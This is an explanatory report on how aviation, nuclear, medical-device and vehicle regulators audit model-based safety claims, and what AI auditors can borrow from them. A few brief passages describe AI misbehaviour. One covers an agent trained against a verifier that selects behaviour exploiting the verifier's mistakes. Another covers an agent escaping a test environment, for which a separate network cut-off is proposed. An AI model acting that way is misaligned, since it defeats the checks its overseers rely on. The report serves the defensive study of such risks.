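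Two models can be separate networks without being independent. The predictors in the slippery zone ensemble were trained on the same data and made the same mistake. Wang and colleagues warn that shared representations and data create common failures, and that a model's value as an evaluator depends partly on how independent it is of the system it evaluates. The maze encoder was only partly independent by this standard, because it used the same camera and the same kind of recorded data as the planner's model.

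Delgrange proposes almost the opposite arrangement, in which AI agents learn *verifiable world models* that a verifier can analyse while the agents are still learning. The verifier would take part in the learning rather than audit it from outside. It would reject risky changes to an agent's behaviour, direct the agent to collect data where the model is unreliable, and issue a certificate covering both the rule and the quality of the model. Delgrange argues that checking a system only after training is too brittle if its surroundings and goals keep changing.

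This could help developers build systems that are easier to audit. The certificate would deserve trust if it included a valid bound on the model's error, but Delgrange says current estimates of this error often assume fixed data or a fully explored environment. A learning agent breaks both assumptions because the places it visits change as it learns. Without a valid bound, training against the verifier could select for behaviour that exploits the verifier's mistakes, just as the planner exploits the model's. The paper is a research proposal and reports no experiments. Its verifier would not replace an auditor whose model played no part in the training.

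The system's predictions are still useful when they are unfavourable. If its model predicts that a plan will break the rule, the auditor has a strong reason to reject the plan, because the planner tends to favour errors that make plans look safer than they are. If the system's model and hers disagree, she knows where to collect more data. If they agree that a plan is safe, she should ask whether both depend on the same sensor. A second network reading the ordinary camera would probably have let the wax overheat too, whereas an infrared camera measured temperature, which the rule was about.

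## How do aviation and nuclear power audit safety claims that rest on models?

Aviation and nuclear regulators accept safety claims that nobody can test directly. A manufacturer can't fly a new aircraft for a billion hours to see whether its controls fail, and an operator can't break a cooling pipe in a working reactor to see whether the fuel survives. Both calculate the answer from a model instead, and the regulator decides what other evidence to require.

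### One failure in a billion hours

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) classifies aircraft system failures by how severe their effects would be. Its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets a limit for each class on the average probability of failure per flight hour.

| Class | Effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possible injuries | about 10⁻⁵ |
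| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people | about 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ |

A catastrophic outcome must also never result from a single failure, even one that meets the numerical limit.

The figure of 10⁻⁹ goes back to British regulators who were certifying Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system failures. Checking this total proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

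The target therefore depends on that count. Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 90 million hours in all. A failure that occurs at the permitted rate has about a 9% chance of happening in that time. If all 100 failures occurred at that rate, we would expect nine accidents, or 90 if there were 1,000 failures. Nobody knows how many ways a general-purpose AI system can fail, so nobody can divide up a risk budget for one in this way.

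Engineers reach such small numbers by multiplying larger ones. In one FAA example, a component has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having already failed unnoticed, and the remaining protection fails at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, so the combined failure rate is 10⁻⁹ per hour. A manufacturer can support each factor with data, but the multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. If one in 100 failures of the remaining protection also disabled the other component, perhaps through a shared power supply, the combined rate would be about 11 times the target.

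The FAA considers a calculation alone generally insufficient to show that a failure is improbable enough, and treats it as a supplement to engineering judgement. It also asks manufacturers to look for common causes of failure.

### Why testing cannot reach the target

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to complete the three billion failure-free hours required to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 10⁻⁹ per hour.

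In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a target about ten times stricter, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. Observing a single failure would then take, on average, more than a million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. They also examined several ways to shorten this time.

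A developer can try to extrapolate from the bugs found so far. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analyzed, a program's failure probability fell from 98% per input to 0.08% as testers removed bugs. But a flight control program that handles ten inputs a second would need a failure probability of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the improvement continued at the same rate, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

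Testing faster than real time helps only if the system normally receives inputs slowly. If it receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to about 1.3 years. This might help with an AI system that makes one important decision a day, if someone can generate realistic cases and judge the answers quickly. It doesn't help with flight controls, which already receive ten or more inputs a second.

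A third method is to have separate teams write the same program and combine the versions' outputs by vote. This would work if the versions failed independently, but Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can establish independence at such low failure rates. Separate networks trained on the same data raise the same problem. In the slippery-zone experiment, a whole ensemble made the same mistake.

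Littlewood likewise concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general industrial standard IEC 61508 still recommends statistical testing, although it notes how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability this way.

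For complex systems, the FAA accepts *development assurance*, in which the developer states every requirement, checks that the design meets it, and keeps evidence of each step. The worse the possible effect of an error, the stricter this process must be. The process doesn't produce a failure probability for the software, so an aircraft's safety assessment combines calculated rates for hardware failures with evidence of careful software development.

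This approach has a good safety record, though it sounds weaker than a measured failure rate. Moy and Ledinot (2013) reported in *Testing or Formal Verification* that since the industry adopted the DO-178B standard in 1992, no deaths had been attributed to software that failed to implement its requirements. That record excludes deaths caused by software that correctly implements a bad requirement. Projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on the rest of development.

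### What a proof can replace

DO-178C, which replaced DO-178B in 2011, describes how developers show that aircraft software meets its requirements. Its supplement DO-333 covers formal methods. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts both, but a developer can't use the supplement without the main standard.

Under DO-178C, developers normally test each requirement and then measure whether the tests exercised the whole structure of the code. This second measurement makes no sense for a proof, which covers every input at once. DO-333 replaces it with four checks:

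- Each requirement has a complete proof, and someone has justified every assumption behind it.
- The requirements specify an output for all input conditions, and the input conditions for every output.
- The code has no unintended connections between inputs and outputs.
- The code contains nothing that doesn't correspond to a requirement.

The second check can find gaps in the stated cases, but not every missing requirement. Moy and Ledinot note that formal methods can't find them all, so people still have to review the list.

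Airbus has used proofs to replace some tests of individual software functions on the A380, A350 and A400M. An engineer writes a contract stating what a function may assume about its inputs and what it must guarantee about its outputs, and a theorem prover checks the function's C code against it. Airbus then has to show that the compiler preserved the proven properties, because the aircraft runs the compiled program and not the C code. Even with this extra work, the proofs took less effort than the tests they replaced, mainly because proofs are easier to repeat after a change.

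Dassault Aviation tried using proofs to check whether abnormal inputs could violate any of several hundred assertions in the flight control software for its Falcon jets. It analyzed the software in units of about 50,000 lines. A tool that calculates a range enclosing every possible value of a variable proved about 85% of the assertions, and the engineers used theorem provers for the rest. The tool uses the same basic idea as enclosing a neural network's outputs in a box, but the engineers had followed design rules that kept the ranges easy to analyze.

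Formal analysis doesn't eliminate testing. Brown, Delseny and colleagues described the supplement in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* (2010), while a committee was still drafting it, and expected testing of the final program to remain mandatory. They wrote that a developer using formal analysis must justify that the notation has a precise meaning, that the method is sound, and that every assumption is acceptable. Assumptions might concern the computer that runs the program or the range of its input data. If a proof assumes that an airspeed reading is always between 0 and 500 knots, the developer has to explain what prevents a faulty sensor from reporting 900.

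The developer must also show that the formal rule is at least as strict as the requirement in ordinary language. Brown and colleagues warn that this can be difficult if the two differ greatly. They also say that most software errors now come from the requirements, which suggests that auditors should check the translation as carefully as the proof.

Cofer and Miller's *DO-333 Case Studies* gives developers worked examples of applying theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation to a flight guidance system, though it does not attempt a complete certification. NASA also funded a simulated qualification of Kind 2, a model checker, because the verification tool may need to pass a review too. Such a review would be a serious obstacle for a verifier like Vibecheck, which an AI system wrote from prompts.

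Most of these practices carry over to the ordinary software around an AI model but fit the model itself badly. DO-178C requires every piece of code to correspond to a requirement, but nobody can say which requirement a particular weight in a neural network implements. SAE and EUROCAE, two standards bodies, set up a joint group in 2019 to write a standard for machine learning in aviation, ARP6983/ED-324. In a 2024 concept paper, the European regulator EASA proposed *learning assurance*, in which a developer defines the conditions where a model will operate and shows that the data represent them. This moves part of the evidence from the code to the data, so an auditor has to judge whether the data cover those conditions well enough.

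When a developer changes approved software, the FAA asks for an analysis of what the change affects and how much verification it requires. If a programmer edits one function, much of the old evidence may remain valid. But retraining a neural network can change every weight, so the network may have no unaffected part whose evidence the auditor can reuse.

### Checking collision advice with a model of motion

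The proofs at Airbus show that code matches its requirements, but not that an aircraft following those requirements avoids other aircraft. For that, Jeannin and colleagues built a model of motion in 2015 for ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the FAA was developing for large aircraft. (The ACAS Xu neural networks were for the unmanned version.)

Their model is *hybrid*, meaning it combines continuous motion with discrete events, such as a new instruction to the pilot. ACAS X tells a pilot to climb or descend at a certain rate. In the model, the aircraft approach each other at a constant horizontal speed, and the pilot accelerates up or down until the aircraft reaches the advised rate. A near collision occurs if the two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

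For each type of advice, the researchers derived a *safe region*, the set of positions and speeds from which following the advice avoids a near collision. They then used a theorem prover to prove that the regions are correct in the model.

In a simple example, two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude, and ACAS X tells one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. If the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of the strength of gravity, the aircraft reaches that rate after 3.1 seconds, having climbed 39 feet. It needs another 2.4 seconds to climb the remaining 61 of the required 100 feet. The advice is therefore safe if the aircraft are more than about 5.6 seconds from coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally. If the pilot takes five seconds to react, the aircraft must be at least 10.6 seconds from coming that close.

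Jeannin and colleagues compared their safe regions with the advice from a development version of ACAS X and found cases where the advice fell outside those regions. Such cases don't always mean that the system would cause a collision, because it may be able to strengthen weak advice in time. Later versions of the proof allowed for this follow-up advice. Still, each case gives the designers a specific situation to investigate.

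This practice carries over well to AI systems that control physical motion. The safe regions don't depend on how ACAS X chooses its advice, so an auditor could use the same formulas to check advice from a neural network. This works because aircraft motion follows well-known equations. The method also relies on an assumption about the pilot's reaction, which no equation of motion justifies.

### When pilots did not respond as assumed

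The Boeing 737 MAX had a control function called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. False readings from this sensor repeatedly activated MCAS on two flights, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined Boeing's safety assessment in recommendations published in September 2019. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognize an unintended MCAS activation and immediately take the right action. Its simulator tests reproduced the nose-down movement but not the sensor failure behind it. On the accident flights, that failure also set off several warnings, and the crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

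Because Boeing assumed pilots would recover, it classified unintended activation in normal flight as "major" rather than catastrophic. A catastrophic classification would have triggered the ban on single failures, so the system could not have relied on one sensor.

A rough calculation shows how much the pilot's response matters. Suppose a sensor fails once in 100,000 flight hours, which is within the limit for a major failure. Nobody dies if pilots always recover, but if they fail to recover once in 100 times, the rate of fatal accidents is 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, which is 100 times the limit for a catastrophic failure.

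The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider how all the cockpit warnings together would affect pilots, and that the FAA develop better ways to validate assumptions about pilots' responses. In 2020, Congress passed a law that called for clearer documentation of failures and pilot response times. Under the FAA's 2024 guidance, which puts this into practice, manufacturers should verify that pilots will notice a warning and can reasonably be expected to act in time. In complex situations, they may need to confirm this in a simulator or in flight.

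The FAA still considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of crew error. If pilots can recognize the warning and their workload isn't excessive, the analysis may assume that they act correctly. This sets the probability of correct action at 1, the most favourable value possible, in a calculation whose result may have to be below 10⁻⁹, although the reluctance to invent a number is understandable.

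AI developers make a similar assumption when they rely on a person to approve an agent's actions. An auditor can test it by mixing harmful requests into the reviewer's normal work, with its usual volume of harmless requests and false alarms, and counting how many of the harmful ones the reviewer approves. If the reviewer approves 5 of 100, the safety assessment should not count on human approval to stop every harmful action.

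Other parts of the FAA's approach suit AI systems. When an aircraft is designed to handle a difficult condition, such as landing in very poor visibility, the manufacturer should usually assign that condition a probability of 1 instead of arguing that it is rare. An auditor of an AI agent could likewise assume that someone will try to manipulate it. Where the FAA can't define suitable scenarios, as with emergency evacuations, it exempts certain equipment from the probability rule and requires particular design features or reliability tests. That seems better than requiring a probability that nobody can support.

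Reliance on experience is the hardest practice to transfer to AI. Engineers can often base assumptions about a new aircraft system on records from similar systems, adjusting for differences in design and use. An AI developer may replace a model within months, and users may give the new model tools that the old one never had, so even a long record for the old model can provide little evidence about the new one.

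### A temperature limit in a computed accident

The US nuclear rule 10 CFR 50.46 closely resembles a formal safety specification checked on a model. It covers loss-of-coolant accidents, in which a pipe breaks and the water cooling the reactor's fuel escapes. Emergency systems must replace the water before the metal tubes around the fuel, called *cladding*, become too hot. At high temperatures, the cladding reacts with steam, which releases more heat and makes the metal brittle.

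The rule requires that the calculated cladding temperature never exceed 2,200 °F (about 1,204 °C). In terms of the warehouse example, the state predicate is "some cladding is hotter than 2,200 °F". The model is a computer program that simulates the flow of water, steam and heat, and the context of use is a set of pipe breaks that must include the most severe ones. Because the limit applies to the calculated temperature, a plant could satisfy it with a poor model, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also regulates the model.

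An operator can use a deliberately pessimistic model that follows assumptions the NRC prescribes. One assumption is that the fuel produces 20% more heat after shutdown than a 1971 industry standard predicted. Since 1988, an operator has also been allowed to use a realistic model, but must compare it with experiments, estimate the uncertainty in its results, and show a high probability that the plant would stay within the limits. The NRC's guidance accepts a probability of 95%.

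The experiments included real accidents in a reactor built for the purpose. The Loss-of-Fluid Test facility in Idaho produced 50 megawatts of heat and ran tests with nuclear fuel from 1978 to 1985. A large commercial reactor produces more than 3,000 megawatts of heat, so engineers must justify applying the results at that scale. They combine such tests with experiments on individual effects, such as how steam cools a hot rod, to check that the program calculates each part correctly and for the right reason.

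The rule also covers errors found after approval. The operator must estimate how much each correction or change to the model alters the peak temperature. If the total exceeds 50 °F, the operator must report it to the NRC within 30 days and propose a schedule for a new analysis or other action. The total uses absolute values, so errors of +30 °F and −30 °F count as 60 °F, even though they cancel in the final temperature. This is a good practice for any auditor, because large errors that happen to cancel are still a reason to trust the model less.

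In 2014 the NRC proposed replacing the rule with a version that better accounts for how cladding becomes brittle. In May 2025 the president ordered the commission to revise its regulations as a whole, with final rules due in November 2026, so the details of these requirements may change. The method of comparing a calculated result with a limit doesn't depend on the exact temperature.

### Why 59 runs can be enough

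A realistic model has many uncertain inputs, such as the reactor's initial power and the rate at which heat leaves the fuel. An operator can draw a value for each input from its estimated distribution, run the simulation, and repeat with new values. The usual standard, "95/95", is 95% confidence that at least 95% of possible runs stay below the limit.

A result that Samuel Wilks published in 1941 gives the number of runs needed. Suppose 5% or more of the possible runs would exceed 2,200 °F. The probability that 59 independent runs all stay below that limit is then at most 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. So if all 59 do, the operator can claim 95/95. With 58 runs, the probability could be as high as 5.1%, which is above the 5% allowed.

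This is the same calculation that required 299 collision-free runs for the warehouse vehicle's 1% limit. The number of runs doesn't depend on how many inputs are uncertain, which makes the method useful when each simulation may take hours. The method is valid only if the operator commits in advance to one set of 59 runs. A plant for which exactly 5% of runs exceed the limit has a 4.8% chance of passing one set, but a 39% chance of passing at least one of ten.

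The 5% chance of exceeding a safety limit applies only after a major pipe has broken. It would be unacceptable if it applied to every day of operation. If such a break happened once in 100,000 years of reactor operation, the limit would be exceeded after a break at most once in two million years. An AI agent often lacks this protection, because an attacker can create the dangerous situation on purpose and try again. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is about 40%.

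The 59 runs also sample only the uncertainties that the analysts put into the model. If none of the runs includes a blocked pipe, or every run uses the same wrong equation for steam, the statistics can't reveal the omission or the error.

### The wave at Fukushima Daiichi

A nuclear plant's safety can depend on an assumption outside the reactor model, as it did at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. The original design assumed a tsunami of 3.1 metres. The operator, TEPCO, had raised this estimate to 6.1 metres by 2009. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the plant off from the power grid, and a tsunami then flooded the site to about 14 or 15 metres above sea level. The ground around the first four reactors was 10 metres above sea level.

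The water disabled most of the backup power, and three reactors lost cooling and melted down. Backup generators protect against a grid failure only if the same event doesn't disable both. A calculation that treated grid and generator failures as independent would have given a very low probability of losing all power, just as a model that treated camera misses as independent made the warehouse look safe.

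In 2008, TEPCO had made a trial calculation that assumed a large earthquake farther south along the offshore trench and gave a maximum tsunami height of 15.7 metres. The company did not strengthen the plant's defences in response before the disaster. In the Bayesian check described earlier, this would be like the auditor dropping the theory that predicts the most harm because she finds it too implausible.

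AI auditors can still learn from how nuclear power handles model error. They can set the limit and the number of runs before seeing any results, test the model against experiments at several scales, and keep a public record of every error found. These practices cost relatively little and don't depend on physics.

Nuclear engineers can trust old experiments because the physics has not changed. Water boils the same way it did in Idaho in 1980, so tests from then are still evidence about reactors today. A test of an AI agent's behavior may stop being evidence when the developer retrains the agent or gives it new tools. Even stable physics was not enough to estimate tsunami risk, because the record of large waves was short compared with the time between them.

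A plant can rely less on the predicted wave height by putting some generators and electrical equipment on higher ground or behind watertight doors. For an AI agent in a test environment, a comparable precaution would be a separate means to cut its network access that still works if the agent escapes in a way the model of the environment left out.

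## How do medical devices and road vehicles qualify a simulation as evidence?

The nuclear cooling rule covers one kind of calculation, so the regulator can specify in detail what the model must contain. Medical regulators receive simulations of bone plates, stents, blood pumps and insulin controllers. No single list of requirements would suit all of these, so the regulators use a general method for deciding how much evidence a model needs.

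The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published this method in 2018 as the standard V&V 40 (V&V is short for verification and validation). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) extended it in guidance for manufacturers, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). The guidance is not legally binding and covers only models built from physical or biological principles, not machine learning.

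### How much evidence a model needs

A manufacturer starts with a *question of interest* about the real device. In an FDA webinar on the guidance, agency scientist Pras Pathmanathan gave "is the device safe" as an example of a question that is too broad. For a metal implant, a better question is whether it resists fatigue fracture under the worst load engineers expect. The manufacturer then writes down the *context of use*, which states what the model will calculate and what other evidence will help answer the question. For the implant, the model could calculate stresses, and physical fatigue tests could provide the other evidence.

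The next step is to rate the *model risk*, which has two parts. The model's influence is high if the simulation is the only evidence, and lower if animal, laboratory or clinical data also count. The consequence of a wrong decision ranges from a minor inconvenience to a patient's death. Neither part depends on the model's accuracy, so even an excellent model is high-risk if it is the only evidence against a fatal failure. The rating determines how much evidence the manufacturer should collect, so it has to come before the results.

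Some of that evidence concerns the computer program. In this field, "verification" means checking that the program solves its equations correctly, not that a system obeys a safety rule. *In silico trials* (Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2021) describes the strictest test, which is to solve a problem with a known answer on finer and finer grids. If the error should shrink with the square of the grid spacing, halving the spacing should cut the error to about a quarter. If the error only halves, the program probably has a bug.

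"Validation" means comparing the model with reality. The manufacturer chooses a level of rigour for each part of the comparison. For the implant, engineers might test one physical sample, several, or enough for a statistical analysis. A medium risk could justify testing several. The FDA recommends that manufacturers discuss the plan with the agency before carrying it out, which makes it harder to lower the standard after a disappointing result.

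The last part is *applicability*, or how closely the validation resembles the intended use. Viceconti and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts how bone will remodel around a hip implant. Engineers may validate it by measuring strain in a synthetic bone on a laboratory bench. If the model's predictions agree with those measurements, that is evidence about strain in synthetic bone, but someone still has to argue that it carries over to living bone in patients of different shapes.

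V&V 40 doesn't turn all this into a credibility score. Brent Craven, another FDA scientist, said in the webinar that the decision rests on a justification that is sometimes "somewhat subjective". A successful review therefore doesn't supply the limit e on model error that a formal guarantee needs. An FDA reviewer said a manufacturer could in theory get a device in the highest risk class approved on simulations alone, but called this "a hard road to travel".

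### Three hundred virtual patients

Type 1 diabetes destroys the cells that make insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An *artificial pancreas* replaces them with a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and a controller that calculates the dose. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, a fall in blood glucose that can be fatal.

The UVA/Padova simulator runs insulin controllers on 100 virtual adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. According to the review *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*, the FDA accepted it in 2008 as a substitute for animal trials of these controllers. The developers generated the virtual patients by drawing the model's parameters from distributions that describe people with type 1 diabetes, and they also simulated sensor and pump errors. *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensors* describes a version with 13 differential equations and 36 physiological parameters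 for each patient. A day of treatment takes less than two seconds to simulate per patient, so a developer can test a controller on all 300 in under ten minutes.

The simulator's results agreed with measurements from real patients, and the virtual patients varied about as much as real ones do. This is similar to what the FDA now calls population-based validation, which requires the virtual patients as a group to resemble the real population but does not match each one to a real person.

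The acceptance covered one step in development. V&V 40 did not exist in 2008, but its terms fit the case well. The question was roughly whether a controller was ready for a supervised trial on people. The simulator's influence was high because it replaced the animal data. The consequence of a wrong answer was limited because clinical staff could watch each patient's glucose and treat a fall. A family would have needed more evidence to rely on the same simulation when deciding whether a child could sleep unattended, because the consequence of a wrong answer would have been much worse.

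The size of the population also limits what a result with no failures can show. Suppose a controller causes no dangerous fall in any of the 100 virtual children. If they are independent draws from the model's population, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the controller would fail in at most about 3% of that population. This claim doesn't hold if she tuned the controller on the same 100 children.

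Later work exposed several errors in the model. The 2008 version underestimated hypoglycaemia, according to *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system*. In 2013 its developers changed how insulin acts at low glucose levels and added glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. According to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, both versions still predicted the same glucose curve for a given meal at breakfast and at dinner, although people's sensitivity to insulin changes during the day. A 2017 version fixed this, and its day-long glucose curves closely matched sensor data from patients. *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* notes that the simulator leaves out physical activity, so passing a simulated test is no evidence of how a device performs during exercise.

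The underestimate of hypoglycaemia is the most serious of these errors for an auditor because it makes a controller look safer than it is. It also shows why human trials had to follow. *Diabetes Technology* warns that good performance in simulation doesn't guarantee good performance in patients, and that simulation only helps developers test extreme situations and rule out poor designs. As *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* explains, a developer can simulate extreme situations such as a sensor that stops sending data, a badly wrong calibration or an unannounced meal, some of which would be unethical to arrange in a clinic. After simulation, patients try the system in a controlled setting before they use it at home.

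### Simulated traffic

In the EU, an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. For fully automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) lists traffic scenarios that the approval must take into account, such as another car cutting in, or a stationary obstacle that becomes visible only when the car ahead changes lanes. Each scenario has endless variants, with different speeds, distances and weather, so manufacturers test many of them in a *virtual toolchain*, a set of linked programs that simulate the vehicle and its surroundings. Separate parts of the regulation cover how to judge whether the toolchain is credible and what manufacturers must report once the vehicles are in use.

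*Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) already set conditions for virtual testing of vehicles in general. The manufacturer must supply the mathematical model and describe each virtual test, including its purpose. If a change to the model or its software is likely to invalidate the validation report, the manufacturer must tell the authority, which may require a new validation. This resembles the nuclear rule on reporting model errors, except that reporting depends on a judgement about validity rather than the size of a temperature change.

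The UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted the first global regulations on fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A manufacturer must present a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk, and must have a system for managing safety throughout the vehicle's life. S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* reports that the manufacturer also needs credible test methods, which include simulation, track tests and driving on real roads.

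Under the UN's approach to simulation credibility, assessors compare simulated results with real-world performance and review how the company manages its models and simulations. The management review matters because a simulator can change after it has been validated. Suppose a company validates its simulator on a test track, and an engineer later replaces the tyre model to make the program run faster. The track comparison is then evidence about the old version of the simulator, which the company no longer uses.

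The context of use matters here too. If engineers validated a simulator against cars cutting in on a dry motorway, the comparison doesn't support its predictions about a pedestrian at night, which depend much more on the simulated camera. A separate UN regulation covers driver-assistance systems, where a person remains responsible for the driving, and has its own annex on the credibility of simulations. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA welcomed the new rules but warned against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

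### A following distance with its assumptions in view

A manufacturer cannot simulate every driving scenario, but a formal rule can cover all of them at once, provided the cars behave as the rule assumes. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed a set of such rules, called *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS). The paper came from Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology.

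The RSS rule for following another car gives a minimum distance d:

d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

Here v is the speed of the car behind and w is the speed of the car in front. The car behind takes ρ seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to a in that time, and then brakes at b or harder. The car in front brakes at B at most. (If the formula gives a negative number, the required distance is zero.)

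The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, and the third is its braking distance from the higher speed it has reached by then. The last term is the front car's stopping distance, which gives the rear car more room to stop because the front car keeps moving forward as it brakes.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, the response takes 1 second, a is 2 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². The distance is then 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres. A car that keeps this distance will not hit the car in front, however that car brakes, as long as the assumptions hold.

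If the front car has better brakes and can slow at 10 m/s², it stops in 20 metres instead of 25, and the required distance rises to 61.5 metres. A car that keeps the distance calculated with the old value can therefore crash. In the worst case, it accelerates for the full second, brakes at only 4 m/s², and hits the stationary car at about 6.3 m/s. If it had held its speed instead of accelerating, it would have stopped 6.5 metres short. The formula combines several worst-case assumptions, so a single wrong number doesn't always cause a crash.

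Other assumptions affect the distance even more.

| Assumption changed | Required distance |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 m |
| Front car can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 61.5 m |
| Response takes 1.5 seconds instead of 1 | 73.4 m |
| Own braking may be as weak as 3 m/s² instead of 4 | 76.7 m |
| Front car may stop dead | 81.5 m |

The last row removes the assumption about the front car's brakes. An extra 25 metres would protect the rear car even if the car in front hit a wall. But 81.5 metres at 20 m/s is a gap of about four seconds, and on a busy road other drivers would keep moving into it. At 56.5 metres, the gap is already 2.8 seconds. Choosing B therefore means deciding how much risk to accept in return for usable roads, and that decision can't be derived by proof. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS's line between assertive and aggressive driving as social, because it depends on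 what a particular society accepts.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that RSS prevents collisions between cars travelling one behind the other. It then derives Python code from the verified model in a way that preserves the proof, and runs that code in a simulator with monitors that measure how well the simulation agrees with the model.

None of this establishes that a particular car can brake at 4 m/s² on a wet road with worn tyres, or that it can measure the distance to the next car accurately. A sensor that overestimates the gap by 5 metres uses up as much margin as the better brakes did. *Algorithmic Ethics* states that RSS would lead to zero accidents if all cars followed its rules, but human drivers often don't, so a car that keeps a safe distance can still be hit from behind.

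### Proof by mileage

A developer could avoid these assumptions by counting accidents on real roads. American drivers are involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher than that. The same reasoning gave the warehouse vehicle's 299 runs.

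A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than 12 years to cover this distance. Even if the cars were twice as safe as human drivers, they would have only about a 22% chance of covering it without a death. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't demonstrate safety before release by test-driving alone.

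Fleets have since covered such distances, but after release. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reports more than 270 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. By its own analysis, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The 82% corresponds to 841 fewer crashes, which implies about 1,030 for human drivers and about 185 for Waymo.

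The mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's figure, but it isn't the proof they described, because their calculation requires a record without deaths and the 95% figure combines deaths with serious injuries. The evidence on injuries is much stronger, because hundreds of events are enough to measure a rate, and the difference between 185 and 1,030 is far too large to be chance. The comparison could still be wrong if the human benchmark is unfair. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets and counts crashes regardless of fault. A journal accepted an earlier version of the analysis, covering 56.7 million miles, in which Waymo found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists.

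Mileage also has a context of use. Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), so their record is weak evidence about driving on a country road in snow. The statistical argument also assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes, as Lorenzo Strigini points out in a discussion that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*.

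Strigini adds that such long distances are necessary only if a clean driving record is the sole evidence. A developer can combine the driving record with a formal rule that covers every way the front car might brake within the stated limit. The record can then reveal errors missing from the model, such as a sensor that misjudges distances at sunset. But it can reveal them only after the cars are on the road, so someone has to accept the cars on weaker evidence first.

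### One use at a time

Both fields approve a model only for a specific use. *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates* applies V&V 40 to one kind of simulation with two uses. The first is checking whether a design change, such as a different number of screw holes, weakens an existing plate. The second is predicting the strength of new shapes, such as plates already curved to fit the rib. A model that ranks similar plates correctly could still mispredict the strength of a curved one, so each use needs its own assessment.

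In practice, researchers adapt models from one use to another. *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models* (Parvinian, Pathmanathan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed simulations for devices that automatically control treatment in intensive care. Several research groups had taken the same model of how blood pressure responds to a drug and altered it to represent other patients. They rarely provided evidence that its output was still realistic after the changes, which the original validation did not cover.

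The method needs few changes for an AI model with a narrow task. The FDA's draft guidance on AI that supports decisions about medicines, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, keeps the question of interest, the context of use and the two-part risk rating. It also covers maintaining a model's credibility over its life cycle.

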